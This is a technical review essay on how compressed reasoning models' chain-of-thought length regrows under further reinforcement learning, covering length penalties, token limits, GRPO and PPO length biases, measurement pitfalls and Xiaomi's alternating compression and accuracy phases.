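# Regrowth of reasoning length when shortened language models are trained further by reinforcement learning

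## How reasoning models are shortened, and how regrowth is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The trace can be much longer than the problem seems to need. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked one such model for 1+1, and it wrote more than a page, using apples, blocks, a number line, Boolean algebra and the Peano axioms, before answering 2. After they trained the model to be brief, its trace was three sentences long.

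Longer reasoning costs more because providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output even though the customer never sees them, and a single response may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, so a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens cost 50 cents. If a customer caps the tokens to save money, the model may reach the cap before it finishes reasoning, and the customer then pays for a response with no visible answer.

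Developers compress a reasoning model by adding a training step that shortens its traces while trying to keep its accuracy. If training then continues with a reward for correct answers only, or with a looser limit on length, the traces may grow longer again, which is called regrowth.

Some background on the training itself. It commonly has two stages. In the first, developers fine-tune the model on example traces, so that it learns to produce similar text. If a stronger model wrote the examples, the result is a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that learned from the traces of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, is the one researchers on trace length keep coming back to ("the 1.5B model" from here on). The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model samples several responses to each problem, known as rollouts, a program scores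 them, and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Under an outcome reward, the score depends on the final answer and nothing else:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward has no length term. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer therefore receives the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000. The paper attributes traces of thousands of tokens to this, which seems hasty, since a reward that doesn't depend on length doesn't favour long answers either. Any drift in length must have another cause, such as the update rule or which rollouts happen to be correct.

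Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Four test sets recur:

- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard competition for school students with 30 questions a year in these test sets. AIME24 is the 2024 set.
- **AMC**, the American Mathematics Competitions, is the easier contest below it. The 2023 test set has 40 questions.
- **MATH500** is a set of 500 problems from the MATH collection, most of them well short of AIME difficulty.
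- **GSM8K** consists of grade-school word problems.

### Three ways to shorten a trace

The most direct way to shorten a model's reasoning is to fine-tune it on short traces. Arora and Zanette had the 1.5B model write eight solutions to each of 3,200 problems, kept the shortest correct solution to each problem that had one, and fine-tuned the model on the roughly 2,200 that remained. Average length on MATH500 fell from 5,310 to 3,701 tokens, and accuracy fell from 84.7% to 77.8%. A 7B model from the same family lost much more accuracy on AIME24, dropping from 55.7% to 20.0% as length fell from 13,173 to 5,604 tokens. The shortening also doesn't reliably carry over to other subjects. In *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 1.5B model on compressed traces as a baseline. Its mathematical responses got shorter, but its responses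 to GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, grew from 8,516 to 10,217 tokens.

A length penalty works inside reinforcement learning, by taking something off the reward for every token. With $c$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a simple version is

$$R = c - \alpha \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ the maximum length and $\alpha$ the strength of the penalty. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this linear term. Take $\alpha = 0.2$ and a maximum of 16,000 tokens: a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.95, and one of 12,000 tokens earns 0.85. Arora and Zanette's version is gentler on hard problems. It penalises only correct responses, and it compares each one with the other correct rollouts for the same problem, so a problem that needs a long solution does not count against the model. It also bounds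 the penalty, so that a correct response always beats a wrong one. There are many further variants. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes penalties whose weight follows the model's current accuracy, and one that holds back the reward for brevity early on, to prevent a collapse in length. In the simple formula and in Arora and Zanette's, setting $\alpha$ to zero brings back the plain outcome reward, and with it goes the only term that was holding length down.

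The remaining method leaves the reward alone and cuts the response off. With a token limit $L$,

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if a correct answer appears within the first } L \text{ tokens} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) treats this truncation as the simplest length penalty. Unlike the linear penalty, it gives correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens the same reward under a 4,000-token limit. Only rollouts that exceed the limit create pressure to shorten, so the pressure fades once nearly all rollouts fit.

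Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, tightened such a limit in rounds. They trained the 1.5B model on 2,470 past AIME and AMC problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens, then 3,000, then 2,000, and stated the limit in the prompt. Over the three rounds, average length on AIME24 fell from 15,484 tokens to 8,301, then 6,389, then 5,631, while accuracy went from 29.4% to 29.0%, then 26.9%, then 27.1%. Hou and colleagues summarise this as half the length for a 2% drop in performance, though the final model's traces are nearly two thirds shorter. Training with the 2,000 limit from the start gave about the same accuracy (27.0%) but a longer average of 7,574 tokens, so tightening the limit in rounds did help here. It helped less with QwQ-32B, a model some twenty times larger, which lost 6.3 percentage points on AIME24 over the same three rounds.

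The 2% loss may be noise, since it amounts to less than one question in 30. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) warns that a single extra AIME question moves a score by about 3.3 points, and in *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), changing only the random seed moved the 1.5B model's AIME24 score between 18.3% and 36.7%. Hou and colleagues averaged 64 samples per question, which makes the score much steadier, but the test still has only 30 questions. The length reduction is far too large to be noise, but it is less certain that another group would get one as large. Cheng and colleagues ran ThinkPrune on the same 1.5B model and report an average reduction of about 31% over seven benchmarks. On MATH500, their responses shortened from 4,869 tokens to 3,518, compared with 5,560 to 1,938 for Hou and colleagues.

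### The share of the saving lost

Regrowth in tokens is hard to compare between models, because 2,000 extra tokens mean one thing after a cut of 3,000 and another after a cut of 10,000. A fraction is more useful:

$$\text{share of the saving lost} = \frac{\text{length after further training} - \text{compressed length}}{\text{original length} - \text{compressed length}}$$

In an invented example, a model writes 10,000 tokens per problem, compression cuts this to 6,000, and further training raises it to 8,000. Compression saved 4,000 tokens and further training added back 2,000, so the share of the saving lost is one half. At $50 per million tokens, the cost per trace falls from 50 cents to 30 and then rises to 40. The share is zero if the whole saving remains and one if none of it does. It exceeds one if the model ends up writing more than it did before compression, and it is negative if further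 training shortens the output again.

The fraction is unreliable when the original saving was small, because measurement noise can then make up much of the numerator. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports three evaluations of one unchanged copy of Qwen3-1.7B, with eight samples per problem and a different random seed each time. Average length on AIME 2024 ranged from 17,907 to 18,647 tokens. A difference of 740 tokens would move the share in the invented example by almost 19 percentage points without any training, though traces half as long presumably vary less. Averaged over four competition sets, the same three evaluations differed by only 61 tokens, which is a good reason not to base a claim of regrowth on AIME alone.

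### Why the original length is not the only comparison

The formula compares the retrained model with the model before compression. Because reinforcement learning can change length by itself, the comparison needs an uncompressed control, which is the same starting model after comparable reinforcement learning without the compression step. This control also represents the realistic alternative to compressing the model first.

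Arora and Zanette's experiments contain a run that shows how much this matters. Alongside the penalised versions of the 1.5B model they trained one with $\alpha = 0$, an outcome reward and nothing more. Average lengths in tokens were:

| Test set | Original model | Outcome reward only | Length penalty, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 5,310 | 3,469 | 2,692 |
| AIME24 | 16,067 | 13,097 | 11,570 |
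| GSM8K | 676 | 1,283 | 688 |

On MATH500, the penalised model's responses were 2,618 tokens shorter than the original model's. Training without a penalty shortened them by 1,841 tokens, so the penalty accounts for at most 777 tokens of the reduction. On GSM8K, the penalised model's responses were no shorter than the original model's, but without the penalty their length nearly doubled. Arora and Zanette suspect that MATH500 and AIME responses became shorter without a penalty because the model had been trained by distillation and not reinforcement learning, or because their training problems were too easy. They did not test either explanation.

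Small technical settings can also determine whether responses get longer or shorter. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by sampling responses to 512 problems at a time and updating on 32 at a time. Response length and test scores both fell. When they kept the reward the same but made the two batch sizes equal, so that every update used fresh rollouts, length rose throughout training. A control therefore has to match the compressed run in its settings as well as its starting model, and one taken from another paper will rarely be suitable.

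The invented model went from 10,000 tokens to 6,000 and then to 8,000, so by the formula it kept half of the saving. If an uncompressed control given the same further training also ends at 8,000, the compression had no effect on the final length, and the developer could have skipped it. If the control ends at 14,000 instead, the compressed model's reasoning is still 6,000 tokens shorter than the control's. The share of the saving lost correctly describes the change in the compressed model, but it is one half in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the compression reduced the final length.

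### Where length measurements go wrong

Many published length curves come from training logs, which cover only the training problems and contain no response longer than the training limit. Hou and colleagues' final model trained under a limit of 2,000 tokens, so its logged average could never exceed 2,000, yet the same model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME24 when allowed 32,768. If someone raised the training limit on such a model, the logged length could jump at the first step, before any weight had changed. Some apparent regrowth after a limit is loosened may therefore be length the model would already have produced under a higher limit. Logged averages can also mislead when they exclude some responses. Nohara and colleagues tried a method that samples 16 responses and trains on the 8 shortest. Early in training, it seemed to produce shorter outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning, but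 only because their code computed the average after discarding the long responses.

The choice of checkpoint also affects measured regrowth. Output length varies from one checkpoint to the next, and a paper on compression has an incentive to report a short one. Hou and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the shortest average output among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their accuracy. This is a sensible way to pick a model but a poor starting point for measuring regrowth, because length tends to rise after a minimum even if the reward stays the same. They chose the checkpoint on AIME22 and AIME23 and reported results on AIME24, which removes some of the luck but not a real dip in length at that point in training. Averaging over several checkpoints before and after the change in reward would be safer.

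The token limit at evaluation time also affects measured length, because it cuts off long answers and so lowers the average. Arora and Zanette evaluated the unmodified 1.5B model on AIME24 under several limits, and its average length was 7,244 tokens at a limit of 8,000, 12,136 at 16,000, and 16,067 at 32,000. Anyone who measured this model with the 8,000 limit before training and the 32,000 limit after would report that its traces had more than doubled, even if training had not changed their length. Even a limit of 32,000 is too low to remove the problem. Nohara and colleagues doubled it to 64,000 and found that most responses that exceeded the lower limit also exceeded the higher one. If 5% of responses never stop, this doubling alone adds about 1,600 tokens to the average.

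Compression shortens traces most on easy problems. Cheng and colleagues' method, which combines a length reward with a bonus for stopping once the model has reached the answer, cut the 7-billion-parameter distilled model's traces by 76% on GSM8K but by 35% on AIME25. An average in tokens over several test sets mostly reflects the hard ones, because their traces are longer, while an average of percentages gives the easy ones equal weight. The two averages can therefore give different figures for how much length was saved and how much of that saving was later lost. *ThinkPrune* mixes up two test sets in its introduction, which gives the 1.5B model more than 15,000 tokens per solution on MATH500. The paper's own results give 5,560 for MATH500, and the larger number fits AIME24.

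## Why a reward for correct answers can lengthen or shorten reasoning

Under an outcome reward, length can change only as a side effect. One possible cause is that correct rollouts differ in length from wrong ones. Training makes the correct ones more likely, which moves the average length toward theirs. Responses then get longer if the model writes less than the length at which it is most accurate, and shorter if it writes more. The other possible cause is the update rule, which may treat long and short responses differently even where length is unrelated to correctness.

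### Selection of longer or shorter rollouts

Take an invented model that writes two kinds of trace. Long traces always reach the correct answer, while short ones are guesses and are right half the time. At the start 5% of its traces are long. In each round of training the model answers many problems, and the developer throws away the wrong answers and fine-tunes it on the rest. Out of 1,000 traces, 50 are long and all of them survive. Of the 950 short ones, 475 survive. Long traces are now 50 out of 525, or 9.5%, and if the model learns to reproduce that mix, it begins the next round there. In general a long share $p$ becomes

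$$p' = \frac{p}{p + \frac{1}{2}(1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

so the share goes from 5% to 9.5%, 17% and 30% in three rounds. The odds are easier to follow: 1 long trace to 19 short ones, then 2 to 19, 4 to 19 and 8 to 19. If long traces have 10,000 tokens and short ones 1,000, the average rises from 1,450 tokens to about 3,670, and accuracy rises from 52.5% to 65%.

The arithmetic comes from Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. They trained small language models from scratch to work out the parity of 50 bits, in effect whether a certain symbol occurs an odd or even number of times. A quarter of the training examples showed the intermediate steps, and the rest gave only the answer. The models learned to solve the task when they wrote out the steps, but guessed when they skipped them. After training switched to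 reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the models' most likely responses went from chance accuracy to 100% after very few samples, and their length grew from 1 token to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues proved the doubling of the odds for a simplified model, assuming that it reproduces the mix of lengths it trains on and never gets better at answering without the steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues found something similar in a real language model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K problems, only 5% of which included the reasoning, and then trained it with GRPO. Its responses lengthened, and it soon matched the accuracy of a model that had seen the reasoning for every problem. The responses then kept getting longer, in a style unlike the fine-tuning examples, which they attribute to material from the model's original training. A compressed reasoning model also produced long traces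 before it was compressed, so it may likewise revert to a style it learned earlier.

But the short traces of a compressed model are usually not guesses. If long traces are correct with probability $a_L$ and short ones with probability $a_S$, each round multiplies the odds of a long trace by $a_L/a_S$. With 84% against 80%, the factor is 1.05 and the odds take about 14 rounds to double. If short traces are correct more often, the factor is below one and length falls. For any mix of lengths $L$, with $c$ again 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not, keeping only the correct rollouts changes the average length by

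$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid c = 1] - \mathbb{E}[L] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, c)}{P(c = 1)}$$

so everything depends on whether longer rollouts for a problem are more or less likely to be correct than shorter ones.

For a compressed model, selection therefore predicts that reasoning will regrow mainly on problems where shorter reasoning lowers accuracy, and that accuracy will rise along with length. Regrowth should also start slowly. If compression has made long traces fifty times rarer, from 5% to 0.1%, the invented model needs between five and six extra rounds to get back to 5%, so their rarity gives little protection against regrowth. Selection can't favor long traces if the model never samples one, but in practice lengths vary continuously and somewhat longer traces will nearly always turn up.

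### What GRPO does with length

Real training rarely throws wrong answers away. GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments on trace length, samples a group of $G$ rollouts for each problem and maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i}{L_i}\right]$$

$$S_i = \sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

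Here $L_i$ is the length of a rollout in tokens, $S_i$ is a sum with one term per token, and $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the updated model's probability for a token divided by the token's probability when it was sampled, and clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single update. If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update makes all the tokens of a correct answer more likely and all those of a wrong answer less likely. If all 8 rollouts are correct or all 8 are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

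The division by $L_i$ creates a length bias. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.001 and each token of the long one −0.0001, so the update penalises the long answer a tenth as much per token. If two correct answers of these lengths have equal positive advantages, the update reinforces each token of the short one ten times as strongly. The division therefore favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones. Which effect is larger depends on how much the lengths vary among the wrong answers and among the correct ones.

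Liu and colleagues drew attention to this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division by length and also the division by the spread of rewards. DAPO keeps a division but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a token's weight no longer depends on the length of its own rollout. Under either variant, the wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same punishment per token as the one of 1,000, and ten times as much in total. (DAPO as published also has a penalty for overlong responses, which Nohara and colleagues switched off for their experiments. A run with that penalty left on doesn't show what an outcome reward does by itself.)

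Some evidence suggests that penalizing long wrong answers matters. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO's division, wrong answers became much longer than correct ones and training was unstable, while the 1.5B model trained stably. They point to a difference in how much the models' response lengths vary. For a single problem, the standard deviation of response length was 110% of the mean for Qwen3-1.7B-Base and 45% for the 1.5B model. Training on only the shortest responses to each problem led to longer outputs than ordinary training later in the run. They suspect that this method discarded long wrong answers that the update would otherwise have penalized.

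If a compressed model's wrong answers are all about equally short, dividing by response length should matter little at first. It should matter more once some wrong answers run long, and switching to Dr. GRPO or DAPO should then weaken the regrowth. The switch can't fully prevent regrowth, because Xiaomi saw reasoning traces grow back under Dr. GRPO.

### Do wrong answers drive length up?

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim, which is that traces grow because training meets too many wrong answers. Most of their argument concerns Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm. PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from any point in a response. A token's advantage depends on how that prediction changes at the token and shortly afterwards, and a factor $\lambda$, set to 0.95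 in their runs, makes later changes count for less. Let $T$ be the length of the response and $R$ the gap between the final reward and the last prediction. For long responses, the average loss per token is then proportional to

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

plus an error of at most about $\epsilon/(1-\lambda)$, where $\epsilon$ here stands for the largest change in the prediction from one token to the next. For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, the main term is 0.01 at 1,000 tokens and 0.001 at 10,000. For a correct answer the loss is negative, and more so if the answer is short. Training lowers the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours long responses when the answer is wrong and short ones when it is right.

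The error term is a problem for this, because it doesn't shrink as the response gets longer. At 10,000 tokens the main term is sure to dominate only if the prediction never moves by more than 0.00005 between neighbouring tokens, and a useful value network ought to move far more than that at the point where a solution goes wrong. This bound is pessimistic, though. If one adds up the changes in the prediction, most of them cancel, and the average loss comes out close to

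$$-\frac{r - V_0}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $r$ is the final reward and $V_0$ the prediction near the start. So the dependence on length survives, but the pressure disappears once the value network correctly expects failure from the beginning. Fatemi and colleagues argue that it never quite gets there, because a penalty on changing the value network keeps its predictions too optimistic about failures.

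The step from loss to behaviour seems weaker to me than the algebra would suggest.

 

An update changes the probabilities of tokens in rollouts whose length is already fixed, so a lower loss for longer responses does not necessarily lead the model to write longer ones. When an answer is wrong, the update makes its tokens less likely, but it reduces each token's probability less if the answer is long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, which is the same bias that GRPO creates by dividing by response length.

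For GRPO, Fatemi and colleagues analyze the token that ends a response. After a wrong answer, the update makes ending at that point less likely, so the model may continue. Their proof holds the earlier tokens fixed, but the update also makes those less likely, including the ones with which the model continued instead of answering. Wrong answers also don't get more total weight on a hard problem. If 1 rollout in 8 is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each of the seven wrong ones has an advantage of −0.38, so the positive and negative totals are equal in size.

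Fatemi and colleagues' experiments give mixed support. They trained the 1.5B model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5, and the loss fell as responses got longer. The loss is divided by response length, so it would have fallen whatever made the responses grow. Training with GRPO on four unsolvable problems instead shortened responses to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, which left only a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and they think this penalty is smaller for short responses. They also trained on three sets of four AIME problems, which the model initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. Length fell as accuracy rose on all three sets, under both algorithms. On the hardest set, about five in six responses were wrong at the start, so a majority of wrong answers is not enough to lengthen responses.

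Problems the model never solves may still push length up under PPO. If they do, regrowth in a compressed model would depend on how difficult the new training problems are. It would also depend on the algorithm, because such problems have zero advantage under GRPO, and dynamic sampling removes them.

Results in *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) suggest that something besides selection can lengthen responses. The researchers trained 7B models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In their main run, average length rose from 500 to 2,000 tokens over 1,000 steps and accuracy rose with it, which is consistent with selection. They also compared a pair of runs in which one model's responses got slightly shorter while its accuracy and reward improved, and the other's kept getting longer with no improvement in either. If long traces had been spreading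 in the second model because they were correct more often, its accuracy should have gone up. The two runs shared a base model and an algorithm but differed in settings and puzzle difficulty, so it's unclear which of these made the responses grow.

### A case where training on correctness shortened traces

Fatemi and colleagues used their theory to design a second phase of training for models that already reason at length. They chose eight problems from the hardest level of the MATH training set. They then trained the 1.5B model and the 7B model from the same family on these problems with PPO, sampling eight responses per problem, each up to 20,000 tokens long. A correct boxed answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong boxed answer −0.5, and a response with no boxed answer −1. Training took fewer than 60 steps for each model.

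| Test set | 1.5B: tokens | 1.5B: accuracy | 7B: tokens | 7B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 84.2% → 81.0% | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| AIME24 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 10,510 → 6,632 | 53.3% → 51.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 70.6% → 69.4% | 5,674 → 3,220 | 89.4% → 88.1% |
| MMLU-STEM | 2,597 → 821 | 40.6% → 53.1% | 1,093 → 701 | 50.7% → 58.1% |

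This is a large reduction for a reward that never compares the lengths of two correct answers. On MATH500, the 1.5B model's answers became almost exactly as short as Hou and colleagues made them with three rounds of token limits (1,938 tokens). Accuracy fell on all three mathematics sets for both models. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, and the average over the four sets rose slightly, but only because of MMLU-STEM, a collection of multiple-choice questions on science and engineering. On AIME24, with four samples per question, the smaller model lost 3 correct samples out of 120, which may be chance. The loss of 3.2 points on MATH500 is based on 2,000 samples and is less likely to be chance.

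The reward also put some pressure on the model to keep responses under the 20,000-token limit, because a response that reached it had no boxed answer and earned −1, the lowest possible score. Fatemi and colleagues also picked checkpoints for short responses at reasonable accuracy, which makes the reduction look larger. When they repeated the experiment on the 1.5B model with GRPO, length fell during the first half of training, but then length and accuracy both fluctuated. They attribute GRPO's trouble with easy problems to advantages vanishing once the model solves every training problem.

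The eight-problem experiment fits Arora and Zanette's guess that easy training problems shortened responses in their run without a penalty. But it also used distilled models, so it can't rule out their other guess, that distillation was the cause. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, found that plain GRPO cut Qwen3-8B's average response over seven mathematics sets from 9,250 to 5,998 tokens while accuracy rose from 68.9% to 70.6%. However, they trained with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the original model averaged more than 12,000 on AIME24, so the limit probably caused much of the shortening.

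If outcome rewards can shorten a model's reasoning when it has not been compressed, then training a model with compressed reasoning further on problems it can solve might not lengthen that reasoning, and may shorten it more.

### How far the model is from its best length

Nohara and colleagues looked for the length at which accuracy is highest. They trained three models on mathematics with the same data and a limit of 16,000 tokens, changing only the method and strength of length control to produce versions with different average lengths. In most cases accuracy rose with length up to a peak and then levelled off or fell. The clearest example is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024. Its best version, trained with a length penalty that is stronger on problems the model usually solves, scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens. The version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The 1.5B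 model showed the same pattern on all four mathematics sets, and on programming problems when they trained it on code. Its peak remained when they gave every version equal computing time and when they raised the evaluation limit to 64,000 tokens.

The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3-1.7B without a penalty did as well as, or slightly better than, its best penalised version. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four sets, accuracy kept rising with length for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues think that even the versions that reasoned longest may have reasoned too briefly for problems that hard.

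They attribute the decline past the peak to scatter among the sampled answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in 9 of 16 samples and seven different wrong answers in the others. Its most frequent answer is correct, but its accuracy across samples is only 56%. As responses got longer, the most frequent answer was correct on more problems, but more of the individual samples differed from it. An outcome reward scores individual samples, so extra length past the peak should not increase the reward.

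One can measure whether longer responses help a particular model during training by comparing rollouts for the same problem. Wang and colleagues computed the correlation between length and correctness among such rollouts and averaged it over problems. This correlation has the same sign as the covariance in the selection formula, at least for each individual problem. Pooling answers to different problems is misleading because hard problems produce both longer traces and more errors. Fatemi and colleagues found that the 1.5B model's correct MATH500 answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, but a gap would exist even if length made no difference on any single problem. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the average correlation was negative at the start, so shorter rollouts were more often correct. As they trained with a length penalty, responses got shorter and the correlation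 moved towards zero, which means brevity gradually lost its advantage. Stronger penalties shortened responses faster but also reduced accuracy sooner.

These results suggest when regrowth should happen, but this is an inference, because neither group removed a penalty and continued training. A model compressed well below its best length should have longer rollouts that are correct more often than its short ones, so an outcome reward should lengthen its traces. If a model is only lightly compressed and its shorter rollouts are still correct more often, the same reward should not lengthen its traces and may keep shortening them. Wang and colleagues applied a penalty that favours the shorter rollouts in each group to two models, with different effects on accuracy. Qwen3-8B's average length fell from 9,250 to 3,967 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 68.9% to 64.4%. The distilled 7B model's length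 fell from 7,624 to 5,792 tokens, but its accuracy rose from 55.6% to 60.6%, as high as with plain GRPO. If the inference is right, Qwen3-8B's traces should regrow much more than the distilled model's once the penalty is removed. Experiments that fine-tune models on short traces before reinforcement learning come closer to testing this.

Training may not simply settle at the best length. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base without a length penalty, its outputs on AIME 2024 ended up nearly twice as long as those of its best-scoring version. They used DAPO's averaging over tokens, so GRPO's division by length can't be the cause. Perhaps the best length was greater for the training problems than for AIME 2024, as it apparently was for AIME 2025. The best length may also change during training. *Critical Thinking* (2025) finds that it differs for each combination of task and model,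 and that it is greater for models that learned to reason by reinforcement learning than for ordinary instruction-tuned models. A single average correlation can also hide opposite tendencies, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because one batch may contain easy problems on which the model writes too much and hard ones on which it writes too little. The same compressed model's answers could then get longer again on AIME problems while they keep getting shorter on GSM8K.

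## Removing a length penalty: Xiaomi's alternating training phases

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) describes training two models at Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, in alternating phases. In accuracy phases, the model receives only the outcome reward, while in short compression phases a length penalty also applies. The accuracy phase after compression is meant to recover any lost accuracy, but because it continues training without the length penalty, it is also the most direct test of regrowth so far. Both models' reasoning traces grew longer again, reversing about half of the reduction from compression in one model and about four fifths in the other.

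### How the penalty works

Li and colleagues penalize length only on problems the model has mastered, by which they mean that every rollout is correct. The model writes several rollouts for each problem, eight in their main experiment. If even one is wrong, all eight earn the ordinary outcome reward. If all are correct, a rollout of length $L$ earns

$$R = 1 - \max\left(0,\ \frac{L - L_{\mathrm{median}}}{L_{\mathrm{longest}} - L_{\mathrm{median}}}\right)$$

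where the median and the longest length come from the same group of rollouts. The shorter half of the group loses nothing. Above the median the penalty grows in a straight line, until the longest rollout loses the whole point.

Suppose a model solves a problem eight times, in 4,000, 5,000, 6,000, 7,000, 9,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens. The median is 8,000. The four rollouts below the median each get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.83, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The average reward is 0.73. Under Dr. GRPO, where the advantage is the reward minus this average, the longest rollout gets −0.73 and the four short ones get +0.27 each, so the 4,000-token rollout has no advantage over the 7,000-token one.

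With the outcome reward alone, every advantage on these problems would be zero, so they provide a training signal only because of the length penalty. Once the penalty is removed, they stop influencing the model. Any direct pressure towards longer traces in the next accuracy phase must therefore come from problems that the model solves only some of the time.

The median comes from the model's latest rollouts, so it falls as the traces get shorter. If every length in the example halved, the new median would be 4,000 tokens, and a 5,000-token rollout would lose a third of its reward, although that length was not penalized before. Unlike a token limit, this penalty keeps pushing lengths down as long as the lengths in a group differ, which matters when compression goes on too long.

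### How much length came back

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on public reasoning traces and then trained it with the outcome reward for 150 steps. They then ran two loops of compression and accuracy training on it. Xiaomi's own MiMo-7B-RL, the second model, had already learned to reason by reinforcement learning, so they started with compression and ran a single loop. In the compression phases, mastered problems made up 40% of each batch.

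| Model and stage | Steps in this stage | Length relative to start | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, start | – | 100% | 23,800 |
| First compression | 15 | 79% | 18,800 |
| Accuracy training | 145 | 90% | 21,400 |
| Second compression | 10 | not stated | – |
| Accuracy training | 280 | 97% | 23,100 |
| MiMo-7B-RL, start | – | 100% | 22,600 |
| Compression | 20 | 84% | 19,000 |
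| Accuracy training | 90 | 97% | 21,900 |

The lengths are averages on validation problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and the start is the moment before the first compression phase. For Qwen3-30B-A3B that is step 150, after the opening round of accuracy training. With this baseline, the shares of the saving lost are

$$\text{Qwen, first loop: } \frac{90 - 79}{100 - 79} \approx 52\%$$

$$\text{MiMo: } \frac{97 - 84}{100 - 84} \approx 81\%$$

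The second loop is harder to score because Li and colleagues don't state how short the traces became. The lowest value marked on their plot is 69%. If the traces got that short, 90% of the saving relative to step 150 was lost by the end. If they only got down to 79% again, 86% was lost. The loop started at 90% and ended with longer traces than that, so measured from its own start, it lost more than 100% of the saving whatever the low point was.

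The second loop also casts doubt on whether length had settled in the first. Li and colleagues describe it as having stabilized 10% below the original after 145 steps, but the second accuracy phase lasted almost twice as long and left a reduction of only 3%. Either the second compression had a less lasting effect, or length was still rising when the first accuracy phase ended.

Compression was much faster than regrowth. The first 15 steps of compression took off 21 percentage points, or 1.4 per step, while the accuracy phase put back 11 points in 145 steps, or 0.08 per step. This difference is useful to developers because a few steps of compression can undo a long period of growth. But because regrowth is slow, a short accuracy phase can make the saving look more durable than it is.

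The 20–40% reduction in length that Li and colleagues claim, with comparable or higher accuracy, describes a model at the end of compression. In their main experiment, they compressed MiMo-7B-RL using DAPO, with mastered problems making up only 10% of each batch. After 170 steps, length had fallen by 18.8% and accuracy by 0.3 points. After 385 steps, length had fallen by 37.5% and accuracy by 2.7 points. They also recommend finishing with an accuracy phase, and the models that went through one kept a reduction of 3% or 10%, which is closer to what a developer who follows the whole recipe should expect.

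The gains in accuracy are also small. Qwen3-30B-A3B ended a little over one point above its starting accuracy, and MiMo-7B-RL gained about one point. The two AIME sets have 60 questions in total, so one point corresponds to less than one question.

### Length kept falling after the penalty had gone

MiMo-7B-RL's responses kept getting shorter for a while after the penalty ended. Accuracy began to recover 15 steps after the switch, and length began to rise only after 25 steps.

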